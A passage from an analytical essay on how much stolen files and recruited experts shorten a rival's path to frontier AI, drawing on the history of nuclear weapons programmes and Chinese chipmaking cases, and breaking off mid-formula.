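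Agents may also leave records that are hard to use. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, the agents produced a sprawling set of folders and wrote papers that the experts found dense and confusing. A thief could steal an enormous number of files and have little idea which ones matter. But one agent also saved an access token, which works much like a password, among the project's files, and that kind of carelessness could make a break-in easier.

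A rival's assistants may also be weaker than the leader's. Lohn noted in April that outsiders could not try Anthropic's Mythos model. Kirgis and colleagues could not properly test Anthropic's strongest system because the company had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research. Lohn estimates that Chinese models are about six months behind, so a Chinese rival might have to wait that long for assistants like the leader's current ones. This would delay the decline in $S$ but not stop it, unless the leader kept its best models private for much longer. A leader could also train its internal models on its engineers' records. Some of the know-how would then be in the model weights, and a thief who took only text and code would not get it.

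The most serious objection is that nobody has shown agents making up for missing skill in a run anywhere near the size of a leading one. PaperRepro's tests involved relatively small programs for tasks such as product recommendation and forecasting, and the researchers had 64 chips in total. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, one agent's last major experiment used three chips for nine hours. By comparison, Meta's OPT-175B run used 992 chips for two months.

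If a mistake in a large training run takes weeks to show, an AI agent can save the rival that time only by preventing the mistake or noticing it earlier. To do either, it would probably need records of similar failures in other large runs, which few developers publish.

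## What nuclear weapons programmes show about transferred information

The Soviet atomic bomb is a famous case of a rival building a leading technology from stolen files. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb, a close copy of an American one, on 29 August 1949, 49 months after the first American test on 16 July 1945. Historians have estimated how long the Soviet Union would have needed without the files, so the case gives rough values for $N$, the time without the transfer, $R$, the time with it, and the time saved.

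### What the Soviet Union received

The most important documents came from Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist at Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the bomb. MacKenzie (1996) writes in *Knowing Machines* that Fuchs gave a courier a description and detailed diagram of the bomb in June 1945, weeks before the first test. A second spy supplied the same design. According to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, a study of spying on the American bomb programme, this reassured the Soviets that the design was not American disinformation. Other spies provided plans of a uranium plant, data on reactors and tiny samples of material.

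The list of known spies may still be incomplete. The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019) reports that two historians had identified Oscar Seborer after 70 years and were still waiting for the US government to release files on his work.

*Notes on Dark Sun* cites a Soviet physicist who found about 10,000 pages of reports, mostly American, in the secret police's safes after the war. At 2 kilobytes a page, they come to about 20 megabytes, which is 2,000 times the 10 kilobytes a month that Dean uses to measure leaks from an AI company. So the Soviet Union had detailed engineering documents as well as short secrets.

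Few Soviet scientists were allowed to read the stolen intelligence. Igor Kurchatov, the programme's scientific head, could not tell his colleagues about the spying, so he suggested promising lines of research at meetings and seminars, and they did the research themselves, according to a summary of David Holloway's history of the programme by Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995). Soviet leaders also saw no urgency until the American bomb existed, so they made little use of the early intelligence. A state that steals AI secrets could lose time in the same way if it hides the theft from most of its engineers.

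After Hiroshima, Stalin made the bomb a top priority. Yuli Khariton, who led the design work, and a few trusted colleagues received Fuchs's documents. They were already working on a design of their own but decided copying the American one was safer. The programme's leaders had reason to fear execution if the first test failed, so they may have cared more about reliability than speed.

### Estimates of the time saved

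Holloway judged that without intelligence about the American bomb, the Soviet Union could have built its own by 1951 or 1952, which is 16 to 40 months after its actual test. Counting from August 1945, the Soviet Union took 48 months. By his estimate it would otherwise have taken 64 to 88, so the stolen documents cut the time by 25 to 45 percent. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* calls this estimate a subjective guess but gives it some weight because Holloway studied the programme so thoroughly.

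The historian Michael Gordin is less sure that the Soviet Union saved any time. Its scientists repeatedly checked the stolen data and had to adapt it, which might have taken as long as working without it. He accepts that the documents spared them a lot of uncertainty. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* replies that checking a design is usually easier than inventing one, which seems right. Khariton also said that Fuchs's information did not much reduce the experimental work, but he had an obvious reason to stress his own scientists' contribution.

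American forecasts from the 1940s provide a separate check on Holloway, because none of them explicitly allowed for the spies. Gordin collected them in *How Long Until Armageddon?*:

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Expected Soviet bomb | Months after the actual test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | About October 1951 | 26 |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | About 1951 | 16 to 28 |
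| CIA, most probable date | September 1948 | Mid-1953 | About 46 |

The physicists' forecasts agree well with Holloway's estimate, but other well-informed people expected the Soviet Union to take far longer. Leslie Groves, the general in charge of the American programme, at one point said 15 to 20 years. Gordin thinks the forecasters also failed to foresee how ruthlessly Stalin would direct the whole economy towards the bomb. Some of the difference between forecast and reality is therefore due to Stalin rather than the spies, who probably saved the Soviet Union closer to 16 months than 46.

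All these figures leave out the value of what the Soviet Union could learn from public information. The United States published an official history of its programme, the Smyth Report, five days after bombing Hiroshima. Soviet planners used it as a checklist of problems and as a textbook for thousands of engineers. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown that bombs made from either of two materials would work, so the Soviet Union could safely concentrate on one of them. OpenAI's announcement of o1 helped its competitors in much the same way.

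### How a shortage of uranium limited the gain

In 1945, an organisation under Groves controlled 97 percent of the world's known uranium. According to Gordin, a lack of uranium, war-damaged industry and the competing needs of civilians slowed the Soviet Union most. The uranium shortage restricted its choice of reactor, according to a review in The New York Review of Books. One type needed heavy water, which the Soviet Union lacked, and the other needed more uranium than it could get.

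The formula for $R$ used so far adds up the time for resources, engineering and skill. In a bomb programme, one group can work on the design while another produces the material, so the slower of the two sets the pace:

$$R \approx \max(t_{\text{material}},\; t_{\text{design}}).$$

Suppose producing the fissile material takes 48 months, and stolen documents cut the design work from 60 months to 30. The programme finishes after 48 months instead of 60, so the documents save it only 12 months. If the design work would have taken only 40 months without them, they save no time.

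A shortage of material can also hide a lack of skill. In the same example, the designers could spend another 18 months learning to make the stolen design work without delaying the bomb. We can't tell how large the skill delay $S$ was for the Soviet designers, because they may have had to wait for material anyway.

Information could also ease the uranium shortage. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* says the Soviet Union's low-grade ore was good enough for making plutonium but would have been a slow and expensive source of enriched uranium. Soviet spies stole a plutonium bomb design and data on reactors, which partly defeated the American attempt to corner the uranium supply. The study suggests that controls on chips and protection of AI secrets may depend on each other in the same way.

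### Britain and France

Britain had experienced people as well as written knowledge. More than 20 British scientists had worked in many of the divisions at Los Alamos, some in central roles. They had to leave their written records behind when the collaboration ended, so they helped compile a working manual from memory. Fuchs was especially useful because he remembered so much and had secretly kept papers for the Soviets.

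Even so, Britain took five years to build a bomb, from 1947 to October 1952. MacKenzie says the scientists knew very clearly what the finished bomb should contain but much less about how to make the parts. They had not been involved in everything at Los Alamos, and they had to repeat experiments because they no longer had the detailed results. An early plan for the whole atomic research establishment, including reactors, provided for fewer than 400 staff. By 1952 the establishment had more than 5,000, over 1,000 of them working on weapons.

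Missing skill explains only part of the five years. Other parts of the British government were slow to release skilled workers, and Britain had less money than the United States to spend on producing the material. The team also changed the design, at first because it worried about safety in flight, so it was building a design that nobody had tested.

France took five years too, and MacKenzie found no evidence that it tried to copy an earlier bomb. A few French scientists had worked on the American programme, but they had helped produce material rather than design weapons. The table gives his approximate dates.

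| Programme | Start | First atomic test | Years | Help from an earlier programme | Further years to a hydrogen bomb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | None | 7 |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | Stolen documents | 4 |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Scientists from Los Alamos | 5 |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | Little or none on design | 8 |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | 9 | Soviet training and equipment, little on design | 3 |

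The British scientists who had worked at Los Alamos may have saved Britain time, even though France built a bomb about as quickly without such people. France started eight years later, when much more was public, and it had been doing atomic research since 1945. Britain's test had also persuaded the French that a country smaller than a superpower could build a bomb. If France had started in 1947 with only what it knew then, it might have needed far longer than five years.

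The last column is a better comparison for a company that already trains large models. The Soviet Union, Britain and China all moved from the atomic bomb to the hydrogen bomb faster than the United States had. China took nine years to build an atomic bomb, then about three to build a hydrogen bomb. MacKenzie concludes that tacit knowledge may matter more for a country's first bomb than for later ones. The three countries were faster partly because they knew a hydrogen bomb was possible, which the Americans had doubted for years.

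### A laboratory with the files and the material

The second American weapons laboratory, which opened at Livermore, California, in September 1952, most closely resembles a well-resourced rival with stolen files. Staff with the right clearance could read everything Los Alamos had written down, and they could use the existing American stock of material, so the resource term $A$ was close to zero. Few of them had designed a weapon before, and the two laboratories got on badly.

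Livermore's first two tests failed in the spring of 1953. A third, in April 1954, produced less than a tenth of its expected yield. The first successful test was in March 1955, 30 months after the laboratory opened. Those 30 months include ordinary design and engineering work, so $S$ was shorter.

The delay was probably much shorter for anyone willing to copy. Livermore deliberately chose not to repeat what Los Alamos had done, which MacKenzie gives as one reason for its early failures. The Soviet Union and Britain both set out to copy, and both succeeded in their first tests. Livermore was therefore more like an AI developer that has the leader's recipe and tries to train something different with it.

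### Pakistan, Libya and Iraq

Pakistan enriched uranium for a bomb using gas centrifuges, which are fast-spinning machines. The metallurgist A. Q. Khan stole the blueprints in the mid-1970s from a Dutch plant belonging to Urenco, a European enrichment company. The National Security Archive's *It would "Not be too Difficult" to Build a Secret Plant* (2012) describes how Pakistan then bought equipment from several suppliers and built a secret plant within a few years. Khan had worked on the project for a Dutch contractor, so he also brought home some experience.

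American officials have also said that China gave Pakistan a detailed design for a bomb that China had already tested. MacKenzie reports that Pakistan still needed several years to master the design. One official compared it to a cookbook, which doesn't guarantee that the first cake will turn out well.

Analysts usually date Pakistan's first usable weapon to the mid-1980s, about ten years after the programme began. In 1960, the American contractor Union Carbide had estimated that building a weapon using centrifuges would take 6.5 years for a country with limited industry, such as Israel or Brazil, and eight years for a non-industrial country with foreign help. Pakistan took longer than either estimate despite having blueprints. However, the estimates may have been too optimistic, and Western governments made half-hearted attempts to stop Pakistan from buying equipment. Without the blueprints,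 Pakistan might have taken much longer.

Libya bought centrifuge parts and a bomb design from Khan's network but gave up its programme in December 2003 without having a working enrichment plant. It told international inspectors that it had nobody qualified to assess the bomb documents. Pakistan and Libya had overlapping designs from the same source, so Pakistan's trained engineers probably explain much of the difference in outcome. But Libya also had much less reason to continue, because it wanted to end its diplomatic isolation.

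Iraq had more money and a larger technical workforce than Libya, and it tried much harder. It searched the open literature thoroughly and bought specialised machines and computer programs abroad. After about 15 years, it still had no bomb by 1991. MacKenzie attributes much of this to a lack of skilled people, although an Israeli air raid in 1981 had also forced Iraq onto a more difficult route.

Neither country had the trained engineers of a well-resourced rival, so their failures are evidence only about buyers that lack them.

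### Three physicists with a library

From 1964 to 1967, Livermore ran a secret project, the Nth Country Experiment. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, the laboratory wanted to know whether a few capable physicists could produce a credible design from unclassified information alone. It chose three who had recently finished their doctorates and knew nothing about nuclear weapons. They spent about three person-years over two and a half years on a design that experts judged credible.

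The experiment puts an upper limit of about 30 months on $N$ for able people producing a paper design with no recipe and no experience. If stolen plans save a rival only this work, they save at most 30 months, and a larger team might have finished sooner. The physicists could also ask for the calculated results of experiments they proposed, so they didn't have to build anything.

We can learn little about $S$ from the experiment, because $S$ is mostly the time needed to get from a design to a working device. The founders of Los Alamos badly underestimated this work. The first plan for the laboratory was for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later, its technical staff numbered about 3,000, many of them doing engineering that the physicists had not expected, as MacKenzie and his co-author Graham Spinardi wrote in The Independent.

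### The dispute over foreign help

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, take the argument for skill furthest. They claim that if everyone stopped designing nuclear weapons for long enough, the knowledge would partly disappear, and a later generation would have to reinvent the bomb instead of copying it. Their evidence includes the history above and interviews with nearly 50 current and former weapons laboratory staff. Many of the designers stressed that computer models could not replace the judgement they had learned from experienced colleagues and from tests.

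The interviews should be discounted somewhat, because a ban on testing was under discussion at the time and designers who opposed it had good reason to say they could not do without tests. Most of the designers interviewed had also worked on sophisticated weapons that leave little room for error. MacKenzie acknowledges both problems. He also says we can't conclude that a bomb takes a certain number of months or years to design, because every programme's timetable depended on its urgency, resources and production of material. This history can therefore support the idea that skill matters, but it can't be used to estimate $S$.

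In a statistical study, the political scientist Matthew Kroenig found that states that received sensitive nuclear assistance were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. *Spreading Temptation* used data on more than 2,000 civil nuclear agreements from 1950 to 2000 and found that even peaceful assistance made states more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed. Neither study estimates how many months assistance saved, and some recipients might have succeeded without it, because a state that badly wants a bomb will also look harder for help.

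Hymans (2011) disagrees in *Proliferation Implications of Civil Nuclear Cooperation*, using Yugoslavia under Tito as his main case. He argues that civil cooperation can weaken a weapons programme, partly because contacts abroad give scientists a way to leave. In a later book, he blames the long delays of many recent programmes on political leaders who interfered with their scientists. Alexander Montgomery, another political scientist, has argued that assistance can impede a programme because engineers who depend on foreign designs and parts may never learn to solve problems themselves.

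Kroenig and Hymans could both be right, because help may raise the average chance of success even if badly managed programmes waste it. In AI, a rival's management may therefore matter about as much as what it steals.

Kemp studied centrifuge development in 20 countries and concluded in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) that nearly all states could now build a simple 1960s-type centrifuge without foreign assistance. In Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), he calls it misguided to believe that most countries' ability to make a bomb depends on importing equipment.

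In one of Kemp's examples, the United States had abandoned centrifuges during the Second World War because they kept breaking down. It later hired Gernot Zippe, an Austrian who had helped develop a much simpler centrifuge as a prisoner in the Soviet Union, and he spent about two years reproducing it at an American university. Around 1960, with good instructions from that work, a Union Carbide team of no more than 15 people learned to make all the components and got a linked group of centrifuges working within 15 months.

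Once the team had the design, $R$ was 15 months and $S$ was less than that. Fifteen months is probably the best upper limit in the nuclear record for a capable team with few shortages. It applies only to a small experimental group of machines, since Union Carbide did not build a full plant. The transfer took Zippe himself two years, longer than copying a blueprint would have taken, even though he was one of the inventors.

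Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists what a state needs for a bomb apart from the will to build one: material, several kinds of specialists, processing plants, computing power, money, a test site and institutions able to manage a huge construction project. Dennis calls the list incomplete, but the absence of a design is telling, because states have rarely failed for lack of one.

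### How well the comparison with AI training holds

AI policy researchers have often turned to this history. In a report on the atomic bomb for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Ord (2022) calls Soviet spying a dramatic success. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* suggests that spying will probably matter most if AI progress depends on a few abstract insights, which are easy to pass on. If progress comes mainly from making models larger, stolen ideas would matter less, although engineering details could still help. The study also suggests that spies probably can't transfer a researcher's sense of which problems are worth pursuing. A rival could bring the spies themselves home, but Soviet officials never fully trusted those who returned.

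Nuclear weapons and AI differ most in the role of material. Most of the effort in the American bomb programme went into producing fissile material, and each new nuclear state had to build an industry to do the same. A well-resourced AI rival already has its chips. Information could therefore save the rival a larger share of the total time than it saved the Soviet Union. But missing skill would also delay the rival directly, because it would not be waiting for anything else. The Soviet case is a better comparison for a rival that is short of chips.

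The pace of testing differs almost as much. Livermore carried out only a few tests in its first two and a half years, and each failure delayed it by months. An AI team can train dozens of small models in that time. If weapons designers mostly learn judgement from tests, AI engineers should learn theirs much faster. Full-size pre-training runs are the exception, since even a rich company can afford only a few a year.

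Bomb components are also harder to copy exactly than software, because materials vary between batches and workers fill gaps in the instructions from experience. The Soviets had to spend time checking that their stolen documents were genuine, while an AI rival can test stolen code by running it.

These differences mean that most nuclear timetables are much too long to use as estimates of $S$ for AI. Britain's five years and China's nine were spent mainly on building an industry. Union Carbide's 15 months is more relevant, but probably still too long for a rival with working code, because the team had to manufacture every component before it could test anything.

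## What Chinese chipmaking shows about recruited engineers and transferred processes

The Soviet Union worked mainly from stolen papers, and Britain relied on people who remembered the work. Several Chinese chipmakers hired engineers from the leading companies and, according to courts or prosecutors, also obtained written processes, yet they remained years behind. Much of the skill may belong to whole teams, so a few dozen recruits can't bring it with them. Or these chipmakers may have had enough skill but lacked equipment, since the United States and its allies have kept the best chipmaking machines out of China.

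A chip factory takes hundreds of steps to build circuits on silicon discs called wafers. Each generation of the process is named in nanometres, though the number is now mostly a label rather than a measurement. A new process is profitable only if its yield, the share of chips that work, is high enough.

### SMIC and the engineers from TSMC

SMIC, founded in Shanghai in 2000, makes chips that other companies design, as TSMC does in Taiwan. TSMC sued SMIC in December 2003, alleging that SMIC had hired more than 100 TSMC employees and asked some of them to bring trade secrets. SMIC settled in January 2005 for $175 million. TSMC sued again in 2006, saying that SMIC had broken the settlement. A California jury found for TSMC in November 2009, and SMIC then agreed to pay another $200 million and give TSMC about 8 percent of its shares.

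None of this brought SMIC level with TSMC. In October 2017, while its best process was still 28-nanometre, SMIC hired Liang Mong-song as co-chief executive. He had spent 17 years at TSMC and then worked for Samsung. SMIC began selling 14-nanometre chips about two years after he arrived and was selling 7-nanometre chips by July 2021.

| Generation | TSMC in volume production | SMIC in production | Lag |
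|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | Late 2011 | Mid-2015 | Almost 4 years |
| 16 or 14 nm | Mid-2015 | Late 2019 | Just over 4 years |
| 7 nm | April 2018 | July 2021 (simple chip), August 2023 (phone processor) | 39 months, or 64 |
| 5 nm | 2020 | Not reached by November 2026 | More than 6 years |

The 39-month figure makes SMIC look a little better than it should, because the company's first 7-nanometre product was a simple chip for mining bitcoin. TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart to learn how they were made, thought in 2022 that the process was a close copy of TSMC's.

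SMIC needed two years for its 14-nanometre process, which puts an upper limit on the skill delay $S$ for a company with experienced recruits. The limit could be too high or too low, because the two years include ordinary engineering and SMIC was already working on the process when Liang came.

Samsung is closer to a well-resourced rival than SMIC is. When it hired Liang in July 2011, it was already one of the world's largest chipmakers and could buy any machine TSMC could. It started volume production of 14-nanometre chips in February 2015, 43 months after hiring him and a few months before TSMC's equivalent. TSMC sued in Taiwan, and the court barred Liang from working for Samsung until the end of 2015. Nobody outside Samsung knows how much he helped it catch up with TSMC, which SMIC has never done.

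### Where SMIC stands in late 2026

TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified SMIC's newest process, N+3, in the Kirin 9030, a phone processor from the Chinese electronics company Huawei. It found that the process is significantly less miniaturised than TSMC's and Samsung's 5-nanometre processes. According to 3DTested, TSMC was making 5-nanometre chips for Huawei by August 2020, shortly before American sanctions stopped the supply.

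A single measurement can make N+3 look more advanced than it is. The research firm SemiAnalysis measured N+3's finest wires at 32.5 nanometres apart, closer than the 36 nanometres in Intel's latest laptop chips. But Tom's Hardware notes that N+3 trails Intel's process by 38 percent in transistors per square millimetre. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that the chip is much less efficient than its global competitors.

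SMIC does not publish its yields, but the Financial Times reported in February 2025 that close to 40 percent of Huawei's AI processors worked, about double the share a year earlier. SMIC's rising sales don't show how its processes compare with the leaders'. *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) reports record quarterly revenue of $3.19 billion, but 90.8 percent of it came from China, where many customers can't buy the leaders' best chips.

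Huawei is now trying to improve its chips without shrinking the transistors. TechRadar's *Huawei says its new smartphone chip is entirely free of any US-made* (2026) describes the Kirin 9050 Pro, which has two layers of circuits bonded face to face through about 50 million connections. Huawei claims a 55 percent gain in density, but nobody has checked this independently. *Huawei нашла новый способ сделать SoC Kirin плотнее, не уменьшая транзисторы* (2026) covers an analysis of photographs of the chip, which suggests that SMIC makes the computing layer with its N+3 process and the memory layer with the older N+2. Huawei reportedly puts the chip only in its most expensive phones. That could mean SMIC has trouble making enough of them, though companies often reserve their best chip for their top products.

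### Fujian Jinhua

Two Chinese companies set out in 2016 to make DRAM, the working memory of computers and phones. One of them, Fujian Jinhua, paid the Taiwanese chipmaker UMC to develop a process for making it, and UMC hired engineers from the American memory maker Micron. In 2018 the US government charged UMC and Jinhua with stealing Micron's trade secrets. UMC pleaded guilty in October 2020 and paid a $60 million fine. A federal judge acquitted Jinhua in February 2024 for insufficient evidence.

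By then Jinhua had lost more than five years. In October 2018, as it was preparing for production, the United States had cut it off from American equipment, and UMC then stopped working on the project. Because Jinhua lost American equipment and UMC's help within days of each other, we can't tell which loss did more damage. According to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026), Jinhua now makes 40,000 to 50,000 wafers a month with a 25-nanometre process, mostly for Huawei. The product is DDR4 memory, which the leading companies are phasing out.

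### CXMT and Samsung's recipe

The other company, CXMT, recruited heavily from Samsung. South Korean courts have convicted several people over Samsung's 18-nanometre DRAM process, which prosecutors say reached CXMT. The Straits Times' *Ex-Samsung engineer handed 6-year jail sentence in South Korea over China leak* reports that one of them, surnamed Kim, was sentenced to more than six years in prison in April 2026 after a retrial and could still appeal.

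The Korean cases give unusually direct evidence of what written instructions add to experience. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaker CXMT allegedly used a written roadmap to steal Samsung DRAM*, CXMT first tried to work out an 18-nanometre process in August 2016 from what its recruits collectively remembered. 채 (2026), in *100% 삼성 것"... 중국 유명 반도체회사, 이런 식으로 제품 만들고 있다*, reports testimony from a former Samsung manager surnamed Jeon that CXMT's first recipe was poor. Then an engineer who had worked on Samsung's process joined CXMT. Investigators found that he had copied process information by hand onto 12 notebook pages before leaving Samsung. CXMT soon completed its 615-step recipe, and the order of the steps hardly changed afterwards.

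If this account is right, experienced engineers could not reconstruct the process from memory, but 12 pages filled most of the gaps for someone who understood them. This supports Aschenbrenner's view that a short secret can be very valuable, although CXMT also hired the person who wrote it down.

Jeon's testimony calls for some caution because he confessed only on appeal, when he had an obvious reason to cooperate. He had denied everything at his first trial and been sentenced to seven years. His job was planning investment in equipment, so he judged the recipe partly from CXMT's spending. In 2018, CXMT ordered 1.5 trillion won's worth of machines at once instead of in stages, and he argued that no company would do that unless it knew its recipe would work. Most of the other defendants deny knowing that anyone had stolen the recipe, and claim that the former Samsung engineers developed the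 process from their own experience and memories.

The recipe did not lead to quick production. Prosecutors say CXMT's plan, "Project Hefei", was to obtain the recipe in September 2016, finish research in July 2017 and start producing wafers by August 2018. According to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT planned to use stolen Samsung IP to develop its DRAM*, CXMT started with an older, 22-nanometre-class process in 2019 and reached the 18-nanometre class only in 2023. That was four and a half to five and a half years later than planned. Samsung had reached the 18-nanometre class in 2016.

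CXMT therefore took 76 to 87 months from the theft to 18-nanometre production. An established company normally needs three to five years for a new generation, according to Tom's Hardware. The difference of 16 to 51 months is a rough guide to how much longer CXMT took because it was a beginner. Missing skill explains only part of this delay, since CXMT also had to found a company, build a factory and bring an intermediate process into production. On the other hand, an established company's three to five years include finding the recipe, and CXMT should have been able to skip much of that.

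CXMT has since become the world's fourth-largest DRAM maker, with 9.5 percent of revenue in the second quarter of 2026. TechInsights measured the smallest features of its fourth-generation process at 14.8 nanometres, and CXMT claims 11.95 for the fifth, which it put into mass production in September. It does much worse with high-bandwidth memory, the stacked DRAM chips that AI processors need for training. Tom's Hardware puts CXMT's yield for the HBM3E type at 20 to 30 percent, compared with about 70 percent at the Korean company SK hynix.

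### A lithography machine built by former ASML engineers

The most advanced chips depend on lithography machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only the Dutch company ASML sells these machines, and it has never delivered one to a customer in China. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype in early 2025. The prototype produced EUV light but had not yet made working chips. The Chinese government wanted it to do so by 2028, but people close to the project considered 2030 more realistic.

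The team included recently retired ASML engineers, some of them working under false names. According to Reuters' sources, reverse-engineering the machine would have been nearly impossible without them, which fits Lohn's remark that building one is hard even with stolen designs. Their experience also seems to have saved a lot of time. ASML built its first prototype in 2001, and factories first made commercial chips with its machines 18 years later, in 2019. If the Chinese prototype makes working chips by 2030, going from prototype to chips will have taken about five years. However, ASML had to prove that the method could work at all, and making working chips on a prototype is a much lower standard than commercial production.

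The project also tries to record manual skill. About 100 recent graduates take apart components from older machines and put them back together, with a camera filming each desk. But Huawei keeps its teams apart, and they don't know what the others are working on. This secrecy probably slows learning, as it did in the Soviet bomb programme.

The main technical obstacle is optics. ASML's machines focus the light with extremely precise mirrors that the German company Zeiss takes months to make, and Chinese institutes have struggled to produce equivalents. The former ASML engineers knew how the whole machine worked, but much of the skill needed to make the mirrors was never at ASML. China's attempts to build the older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines have run into the same problem. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that the leading Chinese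 model uses lenses that Zeiss sells only to ASML.

News since then has been mixed. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* reported in July 2026 that a state-owned company had started mass-producing DUV machines, with about five planned for 2026 and 20 for 2027, but that the machines need more testing and remain far behind ASML's. In October, the start-up Langdao Silex showed a prototype EUV light source, 90 percent of whose components the company says were made in China. The prototype's output is 15 watts, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*, while ASML's production machines use about 250.

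Langdao Silex promises a commercial product in three to five years. Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, reports that some South Korean experts doubt China will have a viable EUV machine within a decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho, said he has yet to hear of a factory using a simpler lithography machine, which China announced several years ago, for mass production. He also suspects that such announcements are meant to persuade Washington that export controls are pointless. The experts may be biased because South Korea's chipmakers compete with China's, but their scepticism is consistent with the gap between the two light sources.

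### Separating skill from denied equipment

| Recipient | Knowledge it obtained | Position by late 2026 | Equipment it lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC | TSMC engineers and trade secrets, later Liang | Short of TSMC's 2020 process | EUV machines |
| Fujian Jinhua | A process developed by UMC, which had hired Micron engineers | 25-nanometre DDR4 | American machines from October 2018 |
| CXMT | Samsung engineers and, prosecutors say, an 18-nanometre recipe | Fifth-generation DRAM, but poor yields in high-bandwidth memory | EUV machines, and other advanced tools after October 2022 |
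| Shenzhen project | Former ASML engineers and parts of old machines | No working chips reported | Zeiss optics |

From 2018 the United States pressed the Dutch government to stop sales of EUV machines to China, and the Dutch issued no licence in 2019. The United States restricted American exports to SMIC in December 2020 and imposed broad limits on equipment for advanced chips in October 2022. If equipment was the main obstacle, SMIC should have fallen further behind TSMC at the first chip generation that TSMC made with EUV.

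TSMC made its first 7-nanometre chips with DUV machines, which SMIC could also buy, and SMIC followed in 39 months. TSMC used EUV for its 5-nanometre process, and SMIC has not matched it after more than six years. In a resignation letter that Chinese media published in December 2020 (he ultimately stayed), Liang said that SMIC had begun work on the hardest parts of 5- and 3-nanometre processes and was only waiting for EUV machines. He was defending his own record, but SMIC's later results fit his claim.

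SMIC has kept making chips by exposing the same layer several times with DUV machines. It also still uses American tools bought before October 2022, so the full effect of that year's rules may not be visible yet.

Memory chips depend less on EUV. Micron made several generations of DRAM without it and adopted it in production only in 2025. CXMT could therefore keep advancing with older machines, and its progress sped up after the 2022 controls. It had needed about seven years to bring the 18-nanometre process into production, but it reached its fifth generation about three years later. For most of those first seven years, CXMT could buy nearly any machine except EUV ones, which nobody then used for memory at this level, so a shortage of equipment can't explain much of the early delay. Inexperience probably explains more of it. CXMT's faster progress afterwards fits MacKenzie's observation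 that countries build their second type of bomb faster than their first.

Jinhua and CXMT both started in 2016 with help from people who had worked for a leading memory maker, but only Jinhua lost access to American machines in 2018. Eight years later, CXMT is several generations ahead. CXMT also had much more money and kept its foreign engineers, so the difference is not due to equipment alone.

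Equipment controls also prevent SMIC's engineers from gaining skill with machines they don't have. If China obtained a working EUV machine tomorrow, SMIC's engineers would still need time to learn a process that TSMC's engineers have run for years. Similarly, when an AI developer has just bought its first very large cluster, its staff may never have handled a training run of that size.

### What carries over to AI training

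A chipmaking recipe gives settings for physical machines, which drift as parts wear and residue builds up. Two machines of the same model can also behave slightly differently, so engineers have to keep adjusting them. This was enough of a problem for Intel that it had a policy called "Copy Exactly!" for moving a process between its own factories, even though it had all the documents and people. By contrast, a program that trains an AI model behaves almost identically in any building with the same type of chip, apart from hardware faults.

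Small errors also add up in a way that they seldom do in training. If a chip works only when each of $n$ steps succeeds, and each step succeeds with probability $p$, the yield is

$$Y = p^n.$$

With CXMT's 615 steps, a success rate of 99.94 percent per step gives a yield of about 69 percent, while 99.77 percent gives 24 percent. Real defects are less regular than this calculation assumes, but it shows how a company can do every step nearly as well as the leader and still throw away most of its chips.

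Learning is also slower in a factory. A wafer takes roughly three months to go through all the steps, so SMIC's two years of work on 14-nanometre chips allowed about eight complete, consecutive rounds of trial and error. Eight training runs as long as R1-Zero's would take just over two months, and eight as long as OPT-175B's would take almost nine. This conversion is crude, because factories start new wafers all the time and can test a few steps separately, much as AI engineers use small models. But it suggests that delays of years in chipmaking correspond to delays of months in AI.

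Supplier networks matter much less to a well-resourced AI rival than to a chipmaker. Hiring ASML's engineers did not give China the skills of Zeiss, which makes ASML's mirrors, and a chipmaker depends on many such suppliers. The nearest equivalent in AI is the supply of advanced chips, which a well-resourced rival has by definition. The rival might still depend on outside companies for training data, but it could hire such companies or build its own much more easily than it could hire or build a maker of precision mirrors.

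The experience of CXMT's recruits is more relevant. They knew the work but, by Jeon's account, could not produce a complete recipe until someone brought notes. A large training recipe also has far more settings than anyone remembers, so a rival that hires a leader's engineers may still gain a lot from the leader's files. Engineers and files together should be more useful than either alone. CXMT's slow progress afterwards is less relevant, because much of the delay came from getting a new factory to work.

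SMIC's problem is most relevant to a rival that has plenty of chips, but of a different kind from the leader's. TSMC's experience with EUV was of limited use to SMIC, which had to reach similar dimensions with DUV machines and more steps. A Chinese developer would be in a similar position if it had to adapt stolen code written for Nvidia chips to Huawei's chips, and engineers hired from the leader might never have used them.

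## What short catch-up times imply for security spending

In AI, unlike chipmaking, most of the evidence points to a skill delay $S$ of months rather than years. Much of this evidence comes from rivals that caught up without stealing anything. If rivals can do that in a few months, theft saves them little time, so a laboratory could reasonably decide to spend less on protecting its methods, even though a thief could soon use them.

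### Why short catch-up supports either conclusion

People who say that rivals catch up quickly may mean that $R$, the time a rival needs with the leader's files, is short, which makes protecting those files worth more. They may also mean that $N$, the time it needs without them, is short, which makes protection worth less.

Take a well-resourced rival, which loses no time obtaining chips or data, and a training run of three months. The files then save it

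$$\max(0,\; N - 3 - S)$$

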